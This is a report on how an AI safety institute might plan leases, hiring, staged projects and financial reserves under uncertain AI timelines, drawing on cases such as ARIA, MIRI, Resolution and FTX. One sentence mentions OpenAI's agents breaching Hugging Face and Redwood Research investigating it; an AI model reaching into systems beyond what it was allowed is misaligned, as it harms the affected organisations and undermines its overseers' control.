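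Simple rules may capture part of the benefit. In Graham and Harvey's survey, 57% of finance chiefs regularly used the payback period, the time a project takes to earn back its cost. Graham and Harvey note that such crude rules often give answers close to those of a full options calculation, especially for very uncertain investments. Textbooks criticise the payback rule because it ignores everything that happens after the cutoff. An institute that requires every project to produce something usable within 18 months is applying a kind of payback rule. This needs no formula, but it would rule out work that takes ten years to mature.

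### Working without agreed probabilities

Trustees can make some of these choices even when deep uncertainty prevents them from agreeing on the probabilities in these sums. If one trustee thinks there is a 40% chance of still needing the office and another thinks 80%, both should prefer the break clause, because it is the better choice whenever that chance is below 85%.

The staged project requires even less agreement among trustees. If stopping is free and the board learns after a year whether the results will be useful, the staged start is worth $3 million × (1 − p) more than full commitment, where p is now the chance that they will be. The staged start is therefore better whenever p is below 100%. Trustees need to discuss p only when deciding whether to start at all, and then they need to agree only on whether it is above 20%.

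The stronger assumption is that the board will know after a year whether the project will be useful. Suppose instead that it gets a signal that is right 80% of the time, both for projects that turn out to be useful and for those that don't. A bad signal lowers the chance of usefulness from 60% to 27%, so the board should stop, while a good signal raises it to 86%, so the board should go on. The staged start is then worth $1.16 million instead of $2.0 million, because the board sometimes stops a good project and sometimes finishes a useless one. If the signal is right less than about 71% of the time, the board should go on even after a bad signal, so the right to stop adds no value.

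A year of AI news could easily be that unreliable. A board that followed forecasters whose medians moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026 would have revised its plans in opposite directions within one project. The institute will get more from the right to stop if it ties the review to something closer to the project, such as whether the officials who asked for the research are still in their posts and still want it. The OECD makes a similar, more general point that waiting can help even when nobody knows the probabilities, but only if people will learn something about them in the meantime.

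People also tend to undervalue options because they are too sure of their forecasts. *Business-Level Expectations and Uncertainty* (Bloom, Davis and colleagues, 2020) found that plant managers' forecast ranges for sales growth were much narrower than the range of actual outcomes. A similarly overconfident board would overestimate the chance of needing the office and refuse a break clause worth having.

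Accurate estimates of a project's value can matter as much as any option. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica which found that quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. The same is true of the institute's project. If its results are worth $6 million instead of $8 million, the value of the staged start falls from $2.0 million to $0.8 million, a loss as large as the whole value of the right to stop. The $8 million is an invented figure, and a real board's estimate would be little better than a guess.

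### What flexible terms cost

Landlords charge for break clauses, which is why the example already includes a 10% higher rent. They may also want a payment from a tenant who leaves early. The clause would still be worth having if the institute had to pay six months' rent, or $330,000, to use it. The expected saving at 60% would fall from $492,000 to $360,000, and the break-even chance from 85% to 82%.

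Fixed-term contracts are harder to justify, because a permanent post already comes with an option to abandon it by giving notice and paying severance. That is often cheap compared with three years of rent, but Pindyck points out that high costs of hiring, training and firing can make investments in new workers partly irreversible. Suppose ending a permanent post costs $100,000, while good candidates want an extra $25,000 a year to accept a two-year contract. If there is a 40% chance that the institute won't need the post after two years, the expected cost of ending it is $40,000, while the premium for the fixed-term contract is $50,000. For the six new posts together, permanent contracts would be $60,000 cheaper. Fixed-term contracts save money only if the chance of ending the post is above 50%, or if candidates ask for less.

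Fixed-term contracts can also make it harder to hire and keep good people. The best candidate may turn down a two-year contract at any salary the institute can afford, and someone who accepts one may start looking for another job after 18 months, just when they have become most useful. An institute that expects to move people between urgent and long-term work could do better by offering permanent posts with broad job descriptions. It would give up some of the option to abandon and gain an option to switch. But severance would come due when money is short, and six payments of $100,000 would take 12% of the institute's reserve.

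Partners may similarly take a project less seriously if the institute can stop it after a year. In the example, the staged start remains better than full commitment unless the right to stop lowers the value of the finished results by more than 25%, from $8 million to below $6 million. A team that needs four years of a ministry's confidential data might well lose that much, but a team that analyses public documents probably wouldn't.

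### Rights that nobody uses

An option is worth the calculated amount only if its holder uses it at the right time. If the board would stop a useless project only half the time, the staged start is worth $1.4 million instead of $2.0 million. That is still more than full commitment is worth, because the right to stop cost nothing. The break clause can lose money if the board fails to use it, because the institute pays the higher rent in every case. At a 60% chance of needing the space, the board has to use the break in at least 38% of the cases where it should, or the fixed lease would have been the better choice.

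There are reasons to expect some failures. *Presidential Address* reports surveys of finance chiefs in which companies' decision rules were "conservative, sticky, simple". Staff whose jobs depend on a project will also have sincere arguments for continuing it another year, and they usually know more about the project than the trustees do.

But carrying on is sometimes right. McDonald and Siegel apply their analysis to scrapping a project as well as to starting one, since scrapping can also be irreversible. A project that has fallen slightly below break-even may recover, and an institute that has dismissed a trained team can't quickly hire it back. The institute should therefore wait until a project is some margin below break-even before stopping it, just as it required a margin above break-even before starting. Pindyck's 1992 paper also describes a model by Jeffrey MacKie-Mason in which investors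 and managers abandon too many projects because they have different interests and different information about costs.

The board can protect itself against both errors by settling the terms of the review before the project begins, including a default action like those in the mixed plan. For the office, the main risk is giving notice too late. If the lease requires six months' notice, the institute has to decide by the end of June 2028, half a year before the early world's deadline and possibly before the evidence is clear. If it misses that date, it will pay $660,000 a year until the end of 2031.

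## How organisations have hired, run long projects and taken on property

The calculations in the last section assume that a board will notice when it should stop something and then stop it. A handful of AI safety organisations have published enough about their decisions for readers to check that assumption. They describe what they expected of AI at the time, what they committed to and, in a few cases, why they changed course. Surviving organisations are overrepresented, because those that run out of money or staff rarely publish an account of it. The reasons given are also the organisations' own, written partly for donors and recruits.

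### Resolution's grant

In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and from the nonprofit Timaeus founded Resolution. It does alignment research and wants AI agents to do much of the work. At the launch, its founders wrote that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, and gave two to three years as an example of a short timeline. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, expects it in roughly that time, according to Reed. The founders still planned to take two years to reach 40 to 80 full-time staff, so if Irving is right, Resolution will reach full size at about the time superintelligence arrives.

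Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported in July that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, confirmed a $160 million grant to Resolution six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and compute needs. Both conditions concern Resolution's growth, not AI timelines or whether the research works. The funder in effect has an option to expand the grant, and can spend about a third of the money elsewhere if good researchers turn the jobs down.

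At the example institute's average cost of $250,000 per person, 80 people would cost $20 million a year and the base would last more than five years. Resolution will spend faster because it pays well above nonprofit norms and buys a lot of compute. At $600,000 per person including compute (an invented figure), the base would pay for 80 people for two and a quarter years, close to Irving's forecast. Compute is probably easier to cut than staff, because an organisation can usually stop buying it sooner.

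The founders are also hedging against failure by pursuing several lines of research and by counting evidence that alignment is very hard as a result worth publishing. Five months after the grant, it is too early to judge the hiring or the research.

Coefficient Giving's own reasoning depended less on transformative AI arriving early. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI and biosecurity work reports moving to shorter timelines but considers most of the work worth doing even if timelines are long. The foundation committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It is moving quickly partly because organisations take time to hire and plan, so they need money before the next wave of donors appears. One team plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years, while the others hedge across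 dates.

The length of such grants matters as much to an institute as their size. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be unsafe, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. A grantee promised three years of income can offer a three-year contract without putting its own reserve at risk. The funder then takes on much of the risk that the forecast will change, and can bear it more easily than the grantee.

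### ARIA stops a competition

The clearest case of a forecast ending a commitment comes from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research others are unlikely to pay for. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme of that name began in early 2024 to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical fields. The £59 million programme had separate strands for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In June 2025, ARIA offered £18 million to a single team to lead the machine-learning strand (*Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025).

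The competition ended without a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. Many of the abilities that the £18 million team was meant to develop now seemed likely to appear soon in ordinary commercial models. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that he would probably choose nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

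A right to stop is little use to a manager who doesn't know he has it. Dalrymple says it had not occurred to him that he could withdraw so late, and a colleague outside the daily running of the programme had to point it out.

ARIA had not yet chosen a team when it withdrew, so it owed a winner nothing, although applicants had presumably spent weeks on their bids. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA later dropped the second phase of the applications strand as well, but it let the first-phase projects, which were already under contract, run to their scheduled end and left the contracts for the mathematical tools unchanged. It moved its applications work towards cybersecurity, where results come faster. ARIA is more cautious in its current funding call. It reviews bids every quarter and may fund nobody, pause the call or close it early.

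METR's measurements support Dalrymple's account of faster progress, but they can't show that stopping was right. Nobody will find out what the £18 million team would have built, or whether a purpose-built tool would have been safer than a commercial model.

The example institute could likewise sign a separate contract with its partners for each phase of a staged project.

### 80,000 Hours keeps a strategy after its forecast moves

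80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to devote its new work to helping people make the transition to AGI go well, citing the plausibility of AGI by 2030. It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, so the decision changed how staff spent their time more than what they believed.

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) sorts existing activities by how much continuing them would take away from work on AI. The organisation kept old articles on other subjects online. It also kept listing jobs outside AI on its job board, though with a higher bar, because listing them hardly slowed the search for AI jobs. However, each new article on another subject took a writer away from AI. The organisation also went ahead with a general career guide, which was nearly finished and had a publisher.

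80,000 Hours moved its forecast later in early 2026, changing "by 2030" to "within the next decade", but kept the same strategy. It said it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance.

80,000 Hours may have kept the strategy because the case for it never depended on a forecast date before 2030, in which case keeping it was sensible. Or its staff may simply have grown used to it. The organisation had planned to identify signs that the new strategy was failing, and had warned that its threshold for changing course would be fairly high. If it had also decided in advance which forecast would prompt a rethink, such as a median date later than 2040, it would be easier to tell which explanation is right.

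80,000 Hours acknowledged in 2025 that its change of focus was a bet and that other areas would get less attention as a result. Its capacity in those areas would be hard to recover quickly. It could commission an article on nuclear security within a month, but any specialists who had left and readers who had gone elsewhere might not return.

### MIRI changes course more than once

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than 20 years. In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, its staff considered AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier, but still saw a medium-to-high chance that it would take longer. They began exploring new safety research, most of it unpublished, and planned to spend about $2.25 million that year.

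Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the new research had "largely failed" by the end of that year. He could not tell whether the cause was the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the subject. The expected date of AGI still affected the decision, because the work seemed to be progressing too slowly to finish before then. Some researchers left, some tried to rescue the work and others began different experiments. MIRI's yearly spending had meanwhile passed $7.4 million, more than three times the plan for 2017. The pandemic accounted for part of that, and the money also paid for other research.

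If AGI had been expected in 50 years, the researchers might have continued for another decade despite the same slow progress. The expected timeline therefore partly explains the loss, but a research programme that its leaders no longer believed in would have struggled under any forecast.

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of its researchers estimated the time to AGI, and the median was nine years. That year MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had lost hope that technical work would finish in time, and had found officials and the public more willing to listen after ChatGPT's release. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. She thought MIRI's advantage still lay in research, including research to support safety standards, and expected little success with regulation in the following one to three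 years.

MIRI's change of purpose also meant changing its staff, and by December 2024 it had spent a year hiring and training people for communications and governance. It had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, but it didn't know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research would fund campaigning.

A year later, MIRI still could not say whether it would hire one or two more people for communications or many more, partly because it didn't know how much money it would have (MIRI, 2025). Its December fundraiser brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports that two donors then gave a combined $12.9 million and that reserves roughly tripled. Money had been limiting MIRI's hiring that winter, and its managers could not have predicted the two gifts by revising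 their estimate of when AGI would arrive.

### A public employer's limits

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of a government department, so ministers and the Treasury set its budgets and pay limits. It can do more within those limits by working with partners. Its Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers, began in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. When UK AISI named the project's first 60 grants, it said total support was £27 million. If all of that went to those 60, the average grant would be £450,000.

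The institute's Alignment Team, which ran the project, then left to help found Resolution, whose unconditional funding is about three times as large. The founders said they moved because automated research needs scale and engineering, so the move is poor evidence that public-sector pay drove them out. It does show one advantage of giving grants over hiring staff, because the sixty outside teams still have their money even though the people who selected them have left, whereas a research group inside the institute would have lost its researchers.

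### Offices and country houses

Property is where an institute might expect a wrong forecast to do the most damage. In the best-known cases, something else went wrong first.

From August 2021 to March 2023, Lightcone, a Berkeley nonprofit, ran shared offices for people working on AI safety and related causes. Each month it paid $70,000 in rent, about $35,000 for food and drink, and $5,000 for contractors. Staff time added perhaps $75,000 a year, bringing the total to about $1.4 million a year. About 500 to 600 people used the space in total.

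Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said his main reason for closing the offices was loss of trust. He thought they were worth having only if the community that used them was doing good, and he had come to doubt that, especially after FTX collapsed. His colleague Ben Pace added that looking after a second site properly would have taken him at least a fifth of every week, and that an office is hard to experiment with once people rely on it. Habryka also worried that the community had sped up AI development, but neither man said that a new forecast had made the space useless.

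Leaving was fairly easy. Staff announced the closure on 26 January and closed the office on 24 March, after interviewing the heads of three resident organisations and 13 other users. At least some of the rooms came from WeWork, which rents out office space, and users could take over the rent. If Lightcone's own rent ended when the office closed, those two months cost it about $140,000. By contrast, the example institute's fixed lease would leave it owing $1.8 million at the end of 2028.

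Lightcone originally planned to move the offices to the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel in Berkeley. It bought the hotel with a loan of about $20 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and instead turned it into Lighthaven, a conference campus. At 5% interest, a loan of that size costs $1 million a year regardless of bookings. Lightcone also budgeted $6.25 million in one year for renovation, which Habryka thought was fairest to spread over five to seven years. If transformative AI made the campus useless after two years, between 60% and 71% of the renovation spending would be wasted. An owner could still sell the property, but the price would depend on the property market after transformative AI.

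Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, took a similar risk in 2022 when it bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a venue for workshops. It bought the house for about £15 million with a grant from Open Philanthropy. It put the house up for sale two years later, after FTX had failed and critics had attacked the purchase as extravagant. Concerns about money and reputation explain the sale better than any change in AI timelines.

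Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and all of them involve donors and critics from the same small community. But they suggest that the example institute should also consider reasons other than AI timelines that it might leave its office. The break clause in the last section pays for itself if the chance of still needing the space after two years is below about 85%. If there is a 20% chance that a lost grant, a dispute or a change of strategy empties the office by then, the clause is worth having even if the board is certain that AI is decades away. If the early world also has a 20% chance, and the two risks are independent, the chance of needing the space falls to 64% and the expected saving rises from $96,000 to about $413,000.

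A new office can also start small. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three people in its San Francisco office in May 2026 and hoped to have at least ten by the end of the year, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

### Four ways to employ people

The table compares permanent posts, fixed-term contracts, fellowships and contractors as ways for an institute to add staff. The entries on retention are inferences from how the contracts work, because these organisations' accounts contain no comparable figures on how long people stay.

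| Form | Speed | Cost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent post | Slow; MIRI took about a year to hire and train new teams | Salary, and severance if the post ends | Usually the best |
| Fixed-term contract | Not much faster to fill | Often higher pay, but little to pay at the end | Depends on what the employer offers next |
| Fellowship | Quick once a programme exists, but tied to its calendar | Stipends, plus a lot of senior staff's time | Low unless fellows get job offers |
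| Contractor | Days or weeks for a well-defined task | A high daily rate and no severance | Low; knowledge leaves with the person |

Organisations also need lasting income to support permanent posts. The research nonprofit FAR.AI could plan a significant expansion of its research after several funders committed money in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

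Fixed-term posts for experienced people can be expensive. Anthropic's new residency pays established scientists and engineers at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for placements of six weeks to six months. A six-month placement would cost $175,000 to $250,000 per resident, before computing and mentors' time. Few nonprofits could match that, and a company can recover the cost by hiring the residents it likes.

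Fellowships take longer to arrange than their length suggests. Most programmes in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of entry routes, recruit once or twice a year and keep applications open only briefly, so an institute that decides in March to take on fellows may have missed the spring intake. By contrast, *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes how a small team designed a two-week course for would-be founders and found 30 participants within a week of getting funding. Writing to likely candidates worked better than advertising. The post appeared before the course started, so it is evidence only about the speed of recruitment.

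If the example institute ran six-month fellowships at its average cost per head, each would cost $125,000. If one fellow in three then took a job there, the institute would have spent $375,000 per recruit, and the fellows' research would have to justify most of that. The fellowships could easily be worth the cost if fellows produce publishable work, but probably wouldn't be if senior staff spend half their time correcting the fellows' work.

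Contractors suit work that people outside the organisation already do well. Two of the people who run ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme day to day come from Pace, an outside firm, so ARIA doesn't need to find them other jobs if it closes the programme.

### AI agents and the next hire

All of these forms put a person in the job. ARIA's decision was partly a choice not to do that. It had planned to pay a team to develop certain abilities, but concluded that commercial models would soon have many of them anyway. For each new post involving similar work, the example institute should ask whether an AI agent will be able to do the job before the recruit has learned it.

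Suppose it takes six months to fill a post and another six for the recruit to become useful. If the institute starts a search in January 2027, it has a useful researcher in January 2028. In the early world, transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, by which time the institute has paid $375,000 for 12 useful months. By contrast, it could give its current staff more AI agents next week and cancel them the week after.

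Agents replace some parts of research better than others. Resolution's founders want agents to run experiments and do mathematics, but think the best people are still better at judging which theorems and experiments are worth pursuing. They are also not confident that automation will work in time, because some mistakes are very hard to catch. Anthropic similarly says it is recruiting senior scientists from other fields because, as models improve, research depends more on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing. Both organisations were advertising for staff when they wrote this, so they had an incentive to say that human judgement matters, but they are also spending money based on that belief.

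In an invented example, a study takes 100 hours of a researcher's time: 30 to choose the question and check the results, and 70 for the work in between. AI agents take over the 70, but their errors raise the other 30 to 45. Each researcher can then complete 2.2 times as many studies, so the institute's 20 staff do what 44 did before. Hiring six more people with good judgement would add as much as hiring 13 did before, but six who could only do the middle part would add nothing, because agents already do it. If the agents' errors raised the 30 hours to 100, there would be no gain.

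More studies are useful only if somebody acts on them. An official who reads four reports a year will not start reading nine just because the institute can now write that many. A governance group in that position should hire somebody officials trust or not hire at all. The case for hiring becomes stronger for a group that tests AI models, because it may have many more tests worth running than people to check them.

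The example institute could therefore start by hiring experienced people for perhaps two of its six posts, in permanent jobs broad enough to change as the agents improve. It could spend the money for routine analysis on contractors and computing, which it can cut at short notice. 80,000 Hours likewise planned to automate more of its work while adding staff.

Under this arrangement, Resolution doesn't plan to recruit researchers who need substantial mentoring, and its founders acknowledge that this may reduce those researchers' opportunities. This would do little harm in the early world, but in the late world it would worsen the shortage of experienced researchers that could follow from planning for one early date. Keeping one of the six posts for a beginner would cost $250,000 a year. Agents can already do much of what a beginner does, so the institute would be paying to develop judgement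 that it may need later.

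## Reserves when donors' wealth depends on AI companies

Many AI safety organisations get their money from people whose wealth is in AI companies. If AI progress stalls and those companies' shares collapse, donations will probably fall just when the organisations learn that they have many more years of work to do.

### What reserves are for

An operating reserve is money an organisation can spend when its income doesn't cover its costs. It can pay salaries while managers look for another funder, or fund an orderly closure. A common rule of thumb is to hold three months' spending, but Irvin and Furneaux (2021) warn in *Surviving the Black Swan Event* that this could be far too little for organisations whose income varies a lot. They measured how much income varied in 25 parts of the nonprofit sector and calculated a reserve target for each.

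Past variation in income can mislead an institute that depends on one or two large grants, because its income looks steady until a funder leaves, and then most of it disappears at once. Such an institute would do better to estimate how long it would take to replace its largest funder.

Many US nonprofits hold no reserve. Calabrese's *Running on Empty* found that size was not an important predictor of how much they saved, so the problem isn't limited to small organisations. Nonprofits may save little because donors judge them by how much they spend. *Do Operating Reserves Stabilize Spending by Nonprofit Organizations?* (Calabrese, 2018) also raises the concern that managers might use a reserve to enrich themselves. A board can reduce that risk by writing down what the reserve is for and who may spend it.

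Surveys from the 2008 recession are better evidence of how nonprofits reacted than of whether reserves helped them survive. In November 2008, the Bridgespan Group (2009) contacted about 800 nonprofit leaders, and just over 100 responded. Among those whose funding had already fallen, more than a third were not cutting costs. Some of them may have had reserves to spend, while others may only have hoped that things would improve. By the following June, two-thirds of the leaders in a later survey were doing contingency planning. During the pandemic, American nonprofits with larger reserves and surpluses made fewer budget cuts. But well-managed organisations may both save more and cope better, so reserves may explain only part of the difference.

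### The FTX collapse

In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund to pay for work on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million. On 10 November its staff resigned together, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

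Some FTX grantees never received money they had been counting on, and others had to return money they already had. Effective Ventures agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. An organisation whose reserve consists of one donor's grant can therefore lose it if that donor goes bankrupt.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was the funder best placed to fill the gap, and it invited applications from grantees who had lost funding. At the same time, it paused most of its own new commitments on long-term risks while it worked out a higher standard for grants. Its main donors, Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had also become poorer that year, because shares in Facebook's parent company fell by almost two-thirds.

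Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, senses that the freewheeling grantmaking of 2022 is returning. He thinks Open Philanthropy should have set aside money to investigate both Bankman-Fried and its own donors. Such an investigation might have exposed the fraud at FTX, but it would not protect a grantee from an ordinary fall in share prices. That kind of fall could also hit many donors on the same day, whereas FTX was a single company.

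### Where the money comes from now

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it personally. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this was a projection, not a commitment, and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. She argues that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. For example, Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate its agents' breach of Hugging Face.

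Two company-linked funds could be larger still. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and the OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in October. But an outside safety institute shouldn't assume that either will support it. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to keep much of its public-benefit work, including safety research, inside the company. The company has suggested that the fund might address AI's effects on jobs.

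Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors widely saw it as a proxy for AI shares, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026). The next day, its first full day of trading, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) reported a fall of 8.5%. A few hours later, Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026) reported a fall of more than 11%. By 25 November the shares were below their $83 offer price (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens*). Many employees had to hold most of their shares through the fall, since they can't sell or give them away until next spring.

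Even if the shares fell to 80% below the offer price, the founders' $112 billion pledge would still be worth about $22 billion, more than 20 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. However, the pledge covers all causes, and the founders could take decades to fulfil it. A crash might therefore leave AI safety organisations with more money than they have today but much less than they had planned for. Those that had already hired in anticipation of the money would be in the most danger.

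Finding more donors won't by itself protect an institute from this risk. Pollard quotes the head of another charity as saying that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, but ten donors who all hold Anthropic shares could cut their grants in the same month. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, so an institute could also lose much of its income if a few of them changed their minds.

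### A stall would cut income and lengthen timelines

Investors pay high prices for AI shares partly because they expect AI to become much more capable. If progress stalled, they would expect less profit, the shares would fall, and donors would have less to give. Transformative AI would also look further away, so an institute would have to keep going for longer with less income.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen of Manifund asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years (Chen, 2026). Chen raised the question at a strategy meeting in October and published it in November for Funding Strategy Week, a discussion of giving on the EA Forum. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, and would have guessed higher themselves. This is a single informal estimate, but even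 a small chance would matter. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, are heavily exposed to AI.

A crash would also be evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose the chance of a crash in the next two years is 2% in the early world and 15% in the middle and late worlds (both figures are invented). A board that gives the early world a 50% probability should then put the overall chance of a crash at 8.5%, with 7.5 percentage points of that coming from the middle and late worlds. If a crash happens, the board should be 88% confident that transformative AI will not arrive by the end of 2028. The institute is therefore most likely to need its reserve in the worlds to which the short plan gives the least weight.

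Shares can also fall when AI progress hasn't stalled, as they did in the autumn. METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic came out only weeks before the listing. According to Sunil, investors were worried about valuations and infrastructure spending, and those worries are compatible with rapid technical progress. The US government might also shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival, a possibility mentioned in one of the exchanges in Chen's post. Donations could then collapse while AI advanced as fast as before, leaving the institute short of money in the early world.

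A deliberate slowdown in AI development could reduce donors' wealth. Fortune (2026) relays an Axios report that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to nothing. An institute that successfully campaigned for a long pause could therefore lose some of the funding that pays its staff. This gives it a stronger reason than most organisations to keep its own money out of AI shares, though it is not a reason to oppose a pause.

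### How long the institute's money lasts

The example institute's runway is its $5 million reserve divided by whatever part of its $5 million yearly spending its grants no longer cover.

| What happens | Yearly shortfall | Reserve | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| All income stops | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | 12 months |
| Income falls by half | $2.5 million | $5.0 million | 24 months |
| Income falls by 80% | $4.0 million | $5.0 million | 15 months |
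| Income falls by half, and so does a reserve held in AI shares | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | 12 months |
| Income falls by 80%, and so does a reserve held in AI shares | $4.0 million | $1.0 million | 3 months |

As an organisation grows, a fixed reserve covers its costs for less time. If the board approved all the proposed commitments and new grants paid for them, the institute would spend $8.1 million a year. Losing half of its income would then exhaust the reserve in 15 months instead of 24. A director who raises money for new posts should therefore ask for money to increase the reserve at the same time.

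The board can also lengthen the runway by cutting costs early. Suppose that income halves and the institute ends four posts, saving $1 million a year after paying $400,000 in severance. The money lasts about 33 months in total if the institute makes these cuts after six months, but only about 25 if it waits 18 months. This is a good reason for the board to decide in advance how large a loss of income should lead to cuts.

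### Would the money matter less after a crash?

One of Chen's commenters suggests that a fall in funding might be acceptable because money would be worth much less in a world where that happened. If a crash means that AI has stalled, the danger is less urgent, so researchers would have years to find solutions and organisations would have time to rebuild. Money spent before a fast transition might do far more good than money saved for a slow one.

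But money would also be scarcer, so each remaining dollar would do more. Cook and Corlouer's best guess is that new research output grows with spending to the power 0.3, which makes the value of one more dollar proportional to spending to the power −0.7. If the whole field's spending fell by 80%, an extra dollar would buy about three times as much new research (5^0.7 ≈ 3.1), and the commenter would be right only if research in that world were less than a third as valuable. If spending fell by half, research would have to be less than about 62% as valuable.

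This calculation leaves out changes in wages. AI companies in trouble would probably lay off skilled people, and an institute could hire some of them for less than they cost now. The commenter's view is therefore most convincing if funding falls mildly and technical progress stalls for a long time. It is much weaker if the money disappears while AI keeps improving.

### Ways to protect the reserve

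The simplest protection is to keep the reserve in cash or short-term government bonds. An institute whose donors own AI shares already gains when those shares rise, because it receives more grants. If it also invests its reserve in AI shares, its grants and its savings both depend on the same companies. A $5 million reserve would gain $5 million if the shares doubled, when money is easy to raise, but lose $2.5 million if they halved, when money is hard to replace. MacAskill and Davidson's case for holding investments that could grow enormously may suit a foundation that can wait, but a small institute may need its reserve to pay salaries next month.

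Donors can also diversify by selling some AI shares before they need the money, though they may have to pay tax and will miss any further rise in the share price. Anthropic's employees mostly can't sell until the spring, so a grantee that expects their money in January is relying on shares those donors can't yet sell.

Multi-year pledges can also lengthen the runway. Suppose one funder has promised half of the institute's income for two years, and the institute's other income falls by 80%. The shortfall is $2 million a year instead of $4 million, which leaves $1 million in reserves when the pledge ends. If this funder then cuts its grants by 80% as well, the reserves last another three months, for a total of 27 months, compared with 15 without the pledge. But a pledge helps only if the donor can pay it, as FTX's grantees discovered. Money already in the bank is safer, unless the donor goes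 bankrupt and creditors can reclaim it.

Funders currently offer very different terms. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers new funds in global health up to 24 or 36 months of support, depending on their size. It describes the increased giving in that area as a temporary surge, meant partly to prepare for new donors. An organisation would be mistaken to treat such a grant as permanent income. On Lightcone Commons, a platform for coordinating large donations, funders commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time. This may attract donors who would not sign a three-year pledge, but it leaves grantees with most of the risk.

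### A reserve floor or spending down

A board that expects AI soon may not want to keep $5 million in the bank. It could set a floor, an amount it will spend only in an emergency, and use the rest for urgent work. The floor depends on how long the institute needs to adjust and what the adjustment costs. Suppose the institute wants nine months to look for money before cutting staff to match its income, and each dismissal costs $100,000.

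| Fall in income | Nine months' shortfall | Severance | Floor | Free to spend now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $1.9 million | $1.0 million for 10 staff | $2.9 million | $2.1 million |
| 80% | $3.0 million | $1.6 million for 16 staff | $4.6 million | $0.4 million |

A further argument for spending down is that, in the early world, even a modest floor wastes money that could have paid for urgent work. The expected waste from a $2.9 million floor is about $580,000 if the early world has a 20% chance of occurring, and $1.45 million if the chance is 50%. The institute could avoid some of this waste by releasing the floor when one of its triggers is met, but it would still need time to spend the money well.

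To compare the two policies, let a dollar spent now be worth 1. Suppose that a saved dollar is worth nothing in the early world, 1 in a later world without a crash, and v in a later world with one. If p is the probability of the early world and c the chance of a crash in the later worlds, saving is better when

(1 − p)(1 − c + cv) > 1

The table gives the value of v at which saving and spending are equally good.

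| Probability of the early world | If a crash has a 15% chance in later worlds | If it has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
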